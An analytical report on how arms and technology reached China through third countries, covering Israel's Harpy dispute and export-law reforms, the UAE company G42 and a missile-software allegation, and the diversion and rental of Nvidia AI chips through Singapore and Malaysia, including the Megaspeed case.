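American anger lasted most of 2005, though in January the Israeli analyst who dismissed the parts as unimportant had predicted that it would fade within six weeks. The Pentagon refused to deal with Yaron, and the chief of staff of the US Air Force called off a visit to Israel. In April the Pentagon stopped giving Israel information about the Joint Strike Fighter, the multinational project that produced the F-35.

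Haaretz reported on June 12 that Washington had also suspended cooperation on equipment for ground troops and wanted details of more than 60 recent Israeli deals with China, according to AFP's *US Demands Answers From Israel Over China Arms Sales* (2005). The United States did not confirm all of these sanctions at the time, but a Pentagon spokesman had said in April that there was some technology "we're not comfortable sharing". *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (Sharp, 2006), a report for Congress, confirms that the United States suspended Israel from the fighter project over the planned upgrade.

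Israel's main penalty was losing access to technology programmes, as a Pentagon spokesman had suggested during the Phalcon dispute. The penalty fitted the American complaint, because sharing less technology could reduce the risk that it might reach China. It also hurt Israel, which could not get comparable technology elsewhere.

Washington reacted strongly to the Harpy work, though it was worth far less than the Phalcon deal, partly because the Bush administration was trying to stop the European Union from lifting its own arms embargo on China. The Forward reports that Europeans pointed to Israel's sales, and that American officials assured them there would be no favouritism. Tolerating the Harpy upgrade would have discredited that assurance.

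Washington had also become less tolerant of such transfers. Derek Mitchell, a former Pentagon director of China affairs who served late in the Clinton administration, told The Forward that Israel had several times re-exported to China equipment built with American technology, and that this had caused concern but little action. He gave no examples in the article, but his remark helps explain why Israeli officials thought a maintenance contract would cause no trouble.

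Some Israelis and American supporters of Israel suspected that Washington's motives were commercial. Tom Neumann, the head of an American pro-Israel defence institute, told JTA that the pressure was "more about competitiveness". Israelis also complained that Washington would not let them sell India the jointly developed Arrow missile while it considered selling India the Patriot. The complaint about India may be fair but, as with the Phalcon, it doesn't explain the pressure over China.

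### What happened to the returned parts

All the accounts agree that China did not receive the upgrade. They disagree about whether it got its property back:

- In early June 2005, JTA described a compromise from the previous month. Israel would repair the weapons without upgrading them, and the United States would drop its demand that Israel confiscate them.
- On June 26, Haaretz reported that under the proposed agreement Israel would not return the components and expected to pay compensation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*.
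- The Middle East Institute says that the United States prevented Israel from returning the drones after it had repaired them.
- Many later summaries say that Israel sent the drones back in 2005 without upgrading them.

JTA and Haaretz were describing terms still under negotiation, so the May compromise may have collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* supports that reading. A Washington expert said in August that a first step would be to terminate the Harpy deal, and the article adds that Israel was still negotiating how much to pay China. No public record shows what happened to the hardware or how much Israel paid. The parts probably stayed in Israel, but the evidence is thin.

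Keeping them would have made little military difference. Shichor pointed out that China already had most if not all of its drones, and he expected it to develop its own version soon. By 2017 China was displaying the ASN-301, an anti-radar drone that closely resembles the Harpy. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, as with the J-10 and the Lavi, but Chinese engineers had possessed the Harpy for nearly two decades. If they copied it, the original sale made that possible, and the later dispute came too late to prevent it.

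China took the cancellation more calmly than the loss of the Phalcon. Lu Jing, an official at its embassy in Tel Aviv, told the Jerusalem Post in February 2005 that China had tried "to put ourselves in your boots". Jiang Zemin had received a personal assurance about the Phalcon, while few people outside the arms trade had heard of the Harpy.

### The August 2005 agreement

Rumsfeld and Mofaz signed a classified memorandum on August 12, according to The Forward, and their ministries announced it four days later. The joint statement, which appears in full in the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), refers only to "problems of the past" that had damaged the relationship and promises further steps to restore confidence. It does not mention China or the Harpy.

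Officials described the contents in general terms. Israel's ambassador, Daniel Ayalon, said the main principle was "mutual consultation". A Pentagon spokesman said American officials would be informed and consulted but would have no veto. The Arms Control Association reported that Israel had not pledged to give advance notice of its exports or obtain American approval. Washington could hardly be consulted without advance notice, so the two governments may have left the details vague on purpose or put them in the classified text.

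Evron describes much stricter American terms. He writes that Washington required a memorandum under which any defence or dual-use export to China would need American approval. His sources are Israeli press reports from June and July 2005, before the signing, so he may be describing what Washington demanded rather than what Israel accepted. He also cites a 2011 report that in practice certain exports to China did need American approval, and that Washington sometimes took so long that Israeli companies lost the deal.

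Washington therefore gained something close to a veto over those items without the legal right to one. It could slow joint projects if Israel ignored its advice, and at first it did not fully restore them. Pentagon officials made full cooperation conditional on Israel carrying out the agreement. Yaron left his post in the late summer of 2005. By January 2006, Sharp was reporting that Israel had cancelled the sale and would take part in the Joint Strike Fighter program.

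### Israel's 2007 export law

Washington blamed the disputes partly on how Israel granted export licences. Until 2006, SIBAT, the Defense Ministry unit that issued the licences, also promoted Israeli arms sales. The Foreign Ministry was largely excluded, so diplomats who could have foreseen trouble with Washington might not know about a deal. Evron writes that security did count in these decisions, but it mostly meant keeping sensitive technology from Israel's enemies, which did not include China.

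In 2006 Israel moved licensing to a new body within the Defense Ministry, usually called the Defense Export Control Agency. The Defense Export Control Law followed in July 2007. It required licences for more activities, gave the Foreign Ministry a formal part in decisions and let officials consider international norms as well as Israel's own defence. If the two ministries disagreed, they could take the case to a higher level. The Defense Ministry still led the process, so the reform reduced the conflict of interest but did not entirely remove it.

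Israel also adopted the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, but did not join the group. Exporters need a licence for listed products, but the lists do not determine which countries a government must refuse. Israel's refusal to sell arms to China is therefore government policy. Evron notes that the restrictions on China go beyond what the 2007 law requires, so a future government could relax them without changing the law.

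In practice, Israeli officials were often stricter than the Americans. Evron reports that the Defense Ministry banned exports of security equipment to China, and that Israeli firms missed out on contracts for the 2008 Beijing Olympics that other Western companies won. Shichor had reported earlier that Washington blocked Israeli firms from bidding directly. Both the ban and the American block may have played a part, because Israeli officials were reluctant to risk angering Washington so soon after the Harpy dispute.

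The agreement largely ended Israel's official arms sales to China. According to Evron, the available evidence suggests that the Harpy deal was the last arms contract between them. Technology continued to reach China through civilian trade, research and investment, and some Israeli companies showed Chinese customers their software's source code to secure a sale. Israeli law required a licence only for products or knowledge on a control list. Israeli defence companies were also free to work with Chinese ones on civilian products.

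### The coolers that reached China in 2013

The agreement was tested in late 2013, when a joint US-Israeli investigation found that an Israeli component had reached China through France. Ricor, a company in northern Israel, makes miniature coolers for infrared sensors, which must be kept very cold so that their own heat doesn't mask the signal from a target. Israel had licensed the coolers for sale to a French firm. American intelligence then traced the firm's equipment to China, according to Aero Defence News' *Israel Replaces Export Control Chief After Tech Transfer to China* (2014).

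Meir Shalit, the head of the export control agency, resigned in December. A Defense Ministry official called the case an "unintentional, procedural lapse", and Israeli sources blamed poor monitoring of where the coolers went after delivery. They said that American officials, including the head of the Pentagon's technology security office, had urged Shalit to stay. But the newspaper Maariv, as summarized by Israel National News, reported that the United States was furious and that Shalit had approved the transfer and apologized to the Americans.

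These versions may describe the same decision. Shalit's agency could have approved the sale to France, and the equipment could then have gone to China without its knowledge. If so, Israel was the original supplier whose technology a company in a friendly country passed on, which is usually the position of the United States in these disputes. Press accounts do not identify any American parts in the coolers, though SpaceDaily describes the transfer as a breach of American rules on what Israel may sell.

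The case is better evidence of weak Israeli checks than of a secret policy to arm China. Israel had a new law and a new agency, but American intelligence traced the equipment. Shalit's resignation and the joint investigation suggest that Israel treated the matter more seriously than it had treated the Harpy at first. At the same time, The Algemeiner (2013) reported that Israeli manufacturers were asking for looser controls so they could sell China older drones and more dual-use goods, arguing that China could now buy such things elsewhere. It also reported that the Economy Ministry was looking for ways to ease the rules.

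### The missile case of 2021

In February 2021 Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, said it had investigated 20 Israelis, including former defence industry employees, for illegally making and selling weapons to an Asian country. According to AFP's *Israelis suspected of selling missiles to 'Asian country'* (2021), the Shin Bet called the weapons armed cruise missiles and said people linked to that country had instructed the suspects and paid them large sums. CTech's *Israeli Defense Industry Executives Among 20 Detained for Illegal Trade* described them as loitering munitions, which, like the Harpy, circle before attacking. The suspects had allegedly tested some of the weapons in Israeli cities.

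The authorities did not name the country at first, but that December prosecutors identified it as China and said they planned to charge ten people and three companies. Israel Hayom's *Israeli defense firms suspected of illegally exporting missiles to China* (2021) reports that the planned charges included money laundering and violations of the 2007 export law. Prosecutors alleged that the owner of Solar Sky, an Israeli company that makes cruise missiles, had brokered the deal. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Chinese buyers were competing for a contract to supply such missiles to China's military.

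The Jerusalem Post says in its opening sentence that the suspects "were indicted", but later says that the state attorney would file an indictment. No verdict has been widely reported, so these remain allegations. The published accounts do not say whether the missiles contained American technology.

In the 1990s, a state-owned company sold China Harpy drones under a contract the government knew about, and the Defense Ministry later defended the work before parliament. In the 2021 case, by contrast, private individuals allegedly built and sold weapons without a permit, and the state investigated them and prepared to prosecute, so it should not be counted as another Israeli government decision to arm China. But if the allegations are true, people who had learned their trade in Israel's defence industry were able to build and test missiles in Israel for a Chinese customer, more than a decade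 after the law meant to prevent this.

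## The United Arab Emirates, G42 and Chinese missiles

In the Phalcon and Harpy disputes, the United States got its way by threatening to withhold aid or technology from Israel. When it grew suspicious of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it offered more technology, on condition that the Emiratis cut some of their ties to China. In 2022 American spy agencies obtained intelligence that the UAE had given the Chinese company Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to the Financial Times (Sevastopulo, *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed*, 2025). The technology allegedly came from G42, the UAE's leading artificial intelligence (AI) company. By July 2026 G42 could buy the most advanced American AI chips without a licence.

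The intelligence is still secret and G42 denies the allegation. No public evidence shows that the technology was American.

### G42 and its Chinese partners

G42, short for Group 42, began in Abu Dhabi in 2018 and applies AI to government services, health care, finance and oil. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan has chaired it since 2021, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, which makes it hard to tell whether the company or the government decided on a given G42 action. Sevastopulo's article attributes the alleged transfer to the UAE in its first sentence and to G42 in its second.

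Huawei, a telecommunications equipment maker under US export restrictions since 2019, provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to Fortune (2023). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran the AI business of DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity company that used former American intelligence hackers to watch the UAE's opponents. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *미 CIA, 'AI 패권' 작전…UAE 기업의 '중국 유착 의혹' 비밀조사* reports that this business agreed with Huawei to develop AI for urban surveillance, and later became G42.

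G42 also worked on virus detection and an Emirati genome project with BGI, a Chinese genetics company that the Pentagon has listed as tied to China's military. These partnerships show that G42 dealt regularly with companies the US government distrusted. They are not evidence that it passed anything on, because they were public and China was the UAE's largest trading partner.

### What the Financial Times reported

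The newspaper spoke to at least a dozen people, but few of them described the central claim in any detail:

- Six people familiar with the intelligence said that China had used technology from G42 to upgrade long-range missiles fired from fighter jets.
- Two of those six said that the technology went to Huawei.
- One of those two, and one other person, identified the missiles as variants of the PL-15 and PL-17.
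- Two people said that the technology involved software to optimise the missiles' flight.
- Another six people said that the intelligence arrived as spy agencies were finding broader signs that the UAE was moving closer to China.

The first six people were describing the same intelligence. Their agreement is good evidence that the intelligence existed, but they are not six independent witnesses to a transfer. The article does not explain how the agencies got the information or how they linked software at Huawei to a missile.

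The PL-15 is China's main long-range air-to-air missile, and the PL-17 is larger and has a longer range. Software could plausibly extend the range of both. A missile's motor burns for only part of the flight, and the missile then coasts. Better software can guide it higher, where the thinner air slows it less, and avoid wasteful turns, so it flies further on the same fuel. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, US officials believed the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

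G42's contribution was probably modest even if the intelligence was right. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) quotes a former CIA expert on the Chinese military as saying that China had spent the 2010s building missiles, including these two, that "leapfrogged their US equivalents in range". G42 was founded in 2018, so it can hardly have been responsible for most of that lead, and the word "key" in the headline seems too strong. The Week also notes that Pakistan claimed to have shot down an Indian aircraft with a PL-15 in May 2025, but nothing published shows that Pakistan's missiles had the alleged upgrade.

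### Whether the technology was American

The Financial Times did not say that it was. Its article says that the exact nature of the technology is unclear and that there is no evidence that transferring it would have broken any law.

That second statement suggests the newspaper's sources did not know of any American content. Huawei was already on the Commerce Department's blacklist in 2022, so G42 would normally have needed a licence to send it software covered by US export rules. If the sources had known the software was US-origin, they would probably have described a violation. This is only an inference, because they may not have known what the software was or may have been unwilling to say.

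Some later accounts are more definite. In 2026 the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee published *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report on the Trump family's business with Emirati officials. It says that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 "providing U.S. technology that it used to enhance China's missile technology". The endnote that appears to support this cites the Financial Times article, which does not call the technology American, though the staff may have known more than they could publish.

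An Indian news article, *Big Expose* (2025), claims that the United States feared the PL-15 might contain Western technology, but the Financial Times text does not say that. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, is more careful in its policy brief *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), which refers to flight software and calls the report unconfirmed. The "new" in the brief's title is misleading, however, because the intelligence was gathered three years earlier.

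If G42 wrote the software itself without controlled American technology, sending it to Huawei was not onward diversion, just as delivering the Phalcon to China would not have been. A partner helping to improve missiles meant for use against American pilots would still be a serious matter for Washington. But it would be evidence about the UAE's loyalties, and only indirect evidence about how safely it keeps American technology.

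### The denials and the doubts

G42 categorically rejected "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". It also said the idea that it had leaked technology to Huawei while Huawei was its supplier was "factually baseless". The supplier relationship is a weak defence, since a customer can also give software or data to its supplier. Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue" and said that no technology from G42 had been used in the way described.

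The article includes no reply from the Emirati government, and none has been widely reported. G42's denial may be the closest to an official response, given who chairs the company.

Sevastopulo reports that many American officials were concerned by the intelligence but a few were more circumspect, and that officials debated whether G42 knew the technology would help the Chinese military. The newspaper could not establish whether G42 knew. William Burns, CIA director at the time, declined to comment.

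An inspection could not easily settle this either, because inspectors can't count copies of software the way they could count Israel's Patriot missiles in 1992. In addition, by the time the allegation became public, G42 said it had replaced much of its Chinese equipment.

### Warnings in 2023 and the break with Chinese suppliers

The intelligence started an argument inside the Biden administration about whether to cooperate more with the UAE on AI if it agreed to stop working with China. Washington already had other worries about the UAE. In 2021 American officials had revealed that China was building what they believed was a military facility at an Abu Dhabi port, close to an air base that US forces use. The UAE said the site was civilian and work had stopped. The Washington Institute writes that the discovery helped derail talks on selling the UAE F-35 fighters.

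The administration sent senior officials to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that his country had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, reportedly told Emirati officials it was "one strike and you're out". When Tahnoon visited in June 2023, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies. The Decoder's summary of a November 2023 New York Times investigation says officials feared that G42 could become a conduit for American technology. Neither account says that they accused G42 of having already passed American technology on.

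The CIA also sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in July 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarizes it. Gannon worked undercover at the US embassy and investigated the company's leaders, partners and security. He also told the Emiratis what Washington wanted them to change.

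The two jobs were hard to combine. When CIA operations turned up suspicious links with Chinese state companies, Gannon discreetly warned Emirati leaders so that they could deal with them, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Spionul american care a deschis porțile Emiratelor Arabe către tehnologia SUA*. The warnings probably ended some of those links sooner. They also revealed to G42 what the CIA could see, and made it harder to learn whether the company would have fixed the problems without being told. The article also says that, according to intercepted communications, China wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. G42 could have been a victim of such theft.

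In December 2023 G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American equipment instead. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2023). The next month a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company. In February 2024 G42 said that its investment arm had sold all its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

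G42 also said that it had removed Huawei equipment worth $150 million, and it accepted an American demand for an outside auditor, according to SBS. Some officials still suspected that it was only pretending to leave China, and asked Gannon to look into its continuing contacts with Chinese state companies. He reported that junior employees might have been acting on their own, and that the contacts did not prove Xiao had broken his promise. The Senate minority report adds that G42's Chinese holdings reportedly went to a new investment firm. A press report in its endnotes names the firm as Lunate, also based in Abu Dhabi. If the same people still controlled the holdings, the sale would have changed little beyond the name of the owner.

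### Microsoft's investment and its assurances

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The deal came with what Microsoft called a binding agreement on security, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Companies made the commitments, so they are not a treaty, although people often call them intergovernmental assurances.

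FDD writes that the Biden administration held up the investment until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks. That June a White House technology adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024).

Nobody has published the full text of the assurances. Microsoft executives gave the most detailed public account to Reuters in May 2024. They said the agreement was meant to stop Chinese entities from using the technology to train AI systems, and required checks on customers' identities. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

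Smith told Reuters that a later phase of the deal could include exporting model weights. He gave no firm date, and the Commerce Department would have to approve it. He acknowledged that developers could not yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", Microsoft's term for a separate, restricted part of a data centre that would hold the chips and the weights.

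Microsoft could export a model's weights to the United Arab Emirates without giving them to G42. To run the model in an Abu Dhabi data centre, Microsoft would have to put the weights on machines there, but it could keep control of those machines and let G42 use the model only by remote access. G42 would then have no copy to pass on, though a thief or a dishonest employee with physical access might still get one. A fine under the contract might discourage G42 from renting computers to a forbidden customer again, but it could not recover copied weights.

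### The chip approvals of 2025

Since October 2023 American companies had needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme that let foreign data centres qualify in advance instead of waiting for a licence for each shipment. ThePrint reported that Washington was worried at the time that chips could reach China through the Middle East.

The Trump administration went much further. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. Four fifths would go to data centres run by American companies and the rest, up to 100,000 a year, to G42. Officials were still wary of G42. The first licence, reported in October, included no chips for the company, and The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that some officials wanted to cut off its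 direct access altogether.

The Financial Times published the missile allegation later that month. FDD responded by calling for a stronger intelligence review and asking the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Less than four weeks later, on November 19, the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 with the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) says the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Saudi company Humain received the same amount.

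The approval doesn't show that officials had found the allegation false. They had known of the intelligence since 2022, so they learned little from the article. They may have thought that the intelligence was weak, that G42 had changed since then, or that the conditions were strict enough even if the allegation was true.

### Licence-free chips in 2026

The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the 2025 agreement reached the country in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, then removed most of the remaining barriers with a rule that took effect on July 10, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule lets Emirati government agencies, eight large American technology companies, G42 and a related company, Core42, receive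 advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies there still need a licence or must apply for approval.

G42's permission has limits that the American companies' permission does not. It covers chips and related computing items, but not the military and space equipment that the rule allows some other recipients to get. It expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone. The rule does not mention model weights or the missile allegation.

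Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* points out that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. The main reason for the change was apparently the UAE's help in the American war against Iran, in which the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes. The Wall Street Journal's report, published by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, says that Emirati officials approached the White House again after the war began and found it more receptive. They had also indicated that G42 planned to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors.

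Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could "keep a data center secure". He was right to separate the two, because a government can be reliable in a war and still have poor control over who uses its computers, or have different interests regarding China. BIS says it works closely with the Emirati authorities and has an export control officer in the country. But The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the agency's head had called its enforcement understaffed.

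Some also suspect that money influenced the decision. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped start. The Senate minority report lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and says they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The timing justifies questions, but the report does not prove that the investment influenced any of the decisions. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives.

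### Did the conditions pull G42 away from China?

Supporters of conditional supply argue that a refusal would have pushed Abu Dhabi towards Beijing, and that G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments because it wanted American chips. A Washington Institute paper argues that the pressure worked because American officials named one company and particular Chinese partners, and that an attack on all of G42 would have failed because the group was too important to the Emirati leadership.

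The effect did not spread far beyond G42. The Emirati telecom company Etisalat had hired Huawei in 2019 to build its mobile network, and the Washington Institute counted four more Emirati deals with Huawei between February 2023 and February 2024, while G42 was pulling out. The UAE seems to have given up Chinese technology where the United States demanded it and kept it elsewhere. That might be enough to protect chips in G42's data centres, but it falls short of the choice between the United States and China that American officials had asked for.

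Critics say the US government rewarded a partner it suspected of helping Chinese missile designers. No public penalty followed the 2022 intelligence, whereas in 2005 the Pentagon cut Israel off from information about the Joint Strike Fighter over an upgrade to a drone that China already owned. Middle East Eye also reports that the sale of F-35s to the UAE stalled under Biden partly because of the country's ties to China. But other countries could conclude from G42's case that they can use close ties to China as a bargaining chip.

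The first argument fits 2023 and 2024 fairly well, because G42 had to make changes before it received much in return. It fits the 2026 rule less well, because Washington granted access under that rule largely for help against Iran, and did so before G42 had become an American company. The April 2027 deadline maintains some of the pressure if BIS is willing to let the permission lapse.

G42's case would be stronger if the auditor confirmed that it had removed the Huawei equipment and cut its remaining Chinese contacts, or if intelligence showed that it had sent nothing more to Huawei after 2023. The most damaging discovery would be that G42's managers had directed the later contacts with Chinese state companies, or still controlled the investments they said they had sold. Proof that the missile software was American and that G42 knew its purpose would also matter a great deal, although it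 would concern conduct from before the United States imposed its conditions.

Counting G42's chips could reveal smuggling, the main concern with chips sold through Southeast Asia, but it would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting chips that never left Abu Dhabi. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced interim rules that extend export controls to some of this remote access. Dent (2026) argues in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that G42's assurances need independent verification, and that data centres in the Gulf must be able to establish who owns the companies renting their computers. An auditor would therefore need G42's customer records as well as the serial numbers of its chips.

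## AI chips sold through Singapore and Malaysia

In the Emirati case it was hard to separate the company from the government, but nobody has shown that a government in Southeast Asia chose to pass anything on. Private companies in the region bought billions of dollars' worth of American AI chips, and US officials suspect that some of them diverted chips to China. American rules have restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies also rented time on chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Diversion was illegal throughout, while renting was largely lawful until November 2026, though the US government now disputes part of that.

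### How a restricted chip reaches China

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. They do the heavy arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Other companies build them into servers, often eight to a machine. To get such a server into China without a licence, someone outside China has to buy it and hide who will use it.

A buyer in Malaysia might order servers for what it says is its own data centre. Until November 2026 the seller normally needed no US licence for that sale, unless it knew that the servers were going on to China or that the buyer had a Chinese parent. After delivery, a broker ships the servers on with papers that misstate the contents or the recipient. A reseller in China then finds a customer, fairly openly because selling these chips is legal there.

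US prosecutors allege that four men in the United States sent about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, according to CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S.* The men allegedly forged contracts and received nearly $4 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments.

A much larger case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company that had no room to store or use so many. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went on to China, but it gives a value only for those it says arrived in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. The charges have not been proven in court.

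Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, while only about 1 percent of its chips were in use there. This gap is weak evidence of how many chips reached China, though it is often cited, because a company can pay from a Singapore office for servers that it lawfully installs elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

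### Renting chips that stay abroad

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware reports that their company had previously rented through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore began to scrutinize such deals more closely, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia instead.

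The servers stayed in Malaysia, but the model that the Chinese company trained on them went back to China. This is remote access rather than onward diversion, although it gives China much of what the chip controls are supposed to deny it. Washington keeps some influence over a rented chip because the data centre can cut off the customer, but it has none over a smuggled chip or a model that is already in China.

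The companies involved had good reason to think that renting out computing power was legal. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its rules, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about Chinese use of rented computing and was still considering how to respond. *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, took this as an acknowledgement that the existing rules did not cover such use.

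Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that two large Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is suspected of diverting chips, but it had a rental business that could explain why it bought so many. The company began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's summary of a New York Times investigation. In 2024 Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, committed it to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the following year.

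Swiftdata, another Singapore company, bought Megaspeed in 2023, but it is unclear who owns Swiftdata. This matters because US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. If a Chinese company still controlled Megaspeed, the sales to it could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

The best public evidence that chips went missing comes from Bloomberg, quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and other trends in AI. From its founding until November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining roughly 50,000 would have cost about $1.7 billion at the average price.

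Some of the missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and the two counts may have used slightly different methods. Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Still, 50,000 GPUs would fill more than 6,000 eight-GPU servers, which are hard to overlook, and Megaspeed has not publicly accounted for the missing chips.

IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China* reports that the Financial Times found trade records for Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The records show that Speedmatrix imported about $4.6 billion worth of goods from Aivres, a US-based server supplier, between December 2024 and December 2025. The total matches Bloomberg's but covers a shorter period. Megaspeed may have done nearly all its buying after late 2024, or the two counts may include different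 goods. Either way, as IBTimes UK points out, imports into Malaysia do not establish how many restricted chips, if any, went on to China.

Some accounts don't distinguish between the chips Megaspeed imported and those that reached China. In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published a study of chip smuggling that puts the company's chip imports at $4.6 billion (C4ADS 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports the study as finding that chips worth that amount had reached China through Megaspeed. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, mentions reports that Alice Huang's network of companies re-exported at least $7.5 billion worth. This exceeds Megaspeed's known imports, so unless the figure is wrong, it must include purchases not counted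 among them.

### The investigation and the blacklisting

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June its agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Speedmatrix records continue for about six months after Nvidia listed Megaspeed. If servers kept arriving in that time, Aivres may have been filling earlier orders, or Nvidia's list may not have applied to the companies that build its chips into servers.

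Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. Josephine Teo, its digital development minister, said Singapore learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore later asked for American help getting information from Supermicro, which it believed was involved in the transactions, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained that it had received little. Investigators in Singapore can establish that a server left the country, but they often need the seller's records to identify it.

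Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls. It also says that it has hired outside lawyers to look into the allegations and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

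On the day of his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules, which BIS will probably refuse. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, who said the department still had to explain "why this took so long".

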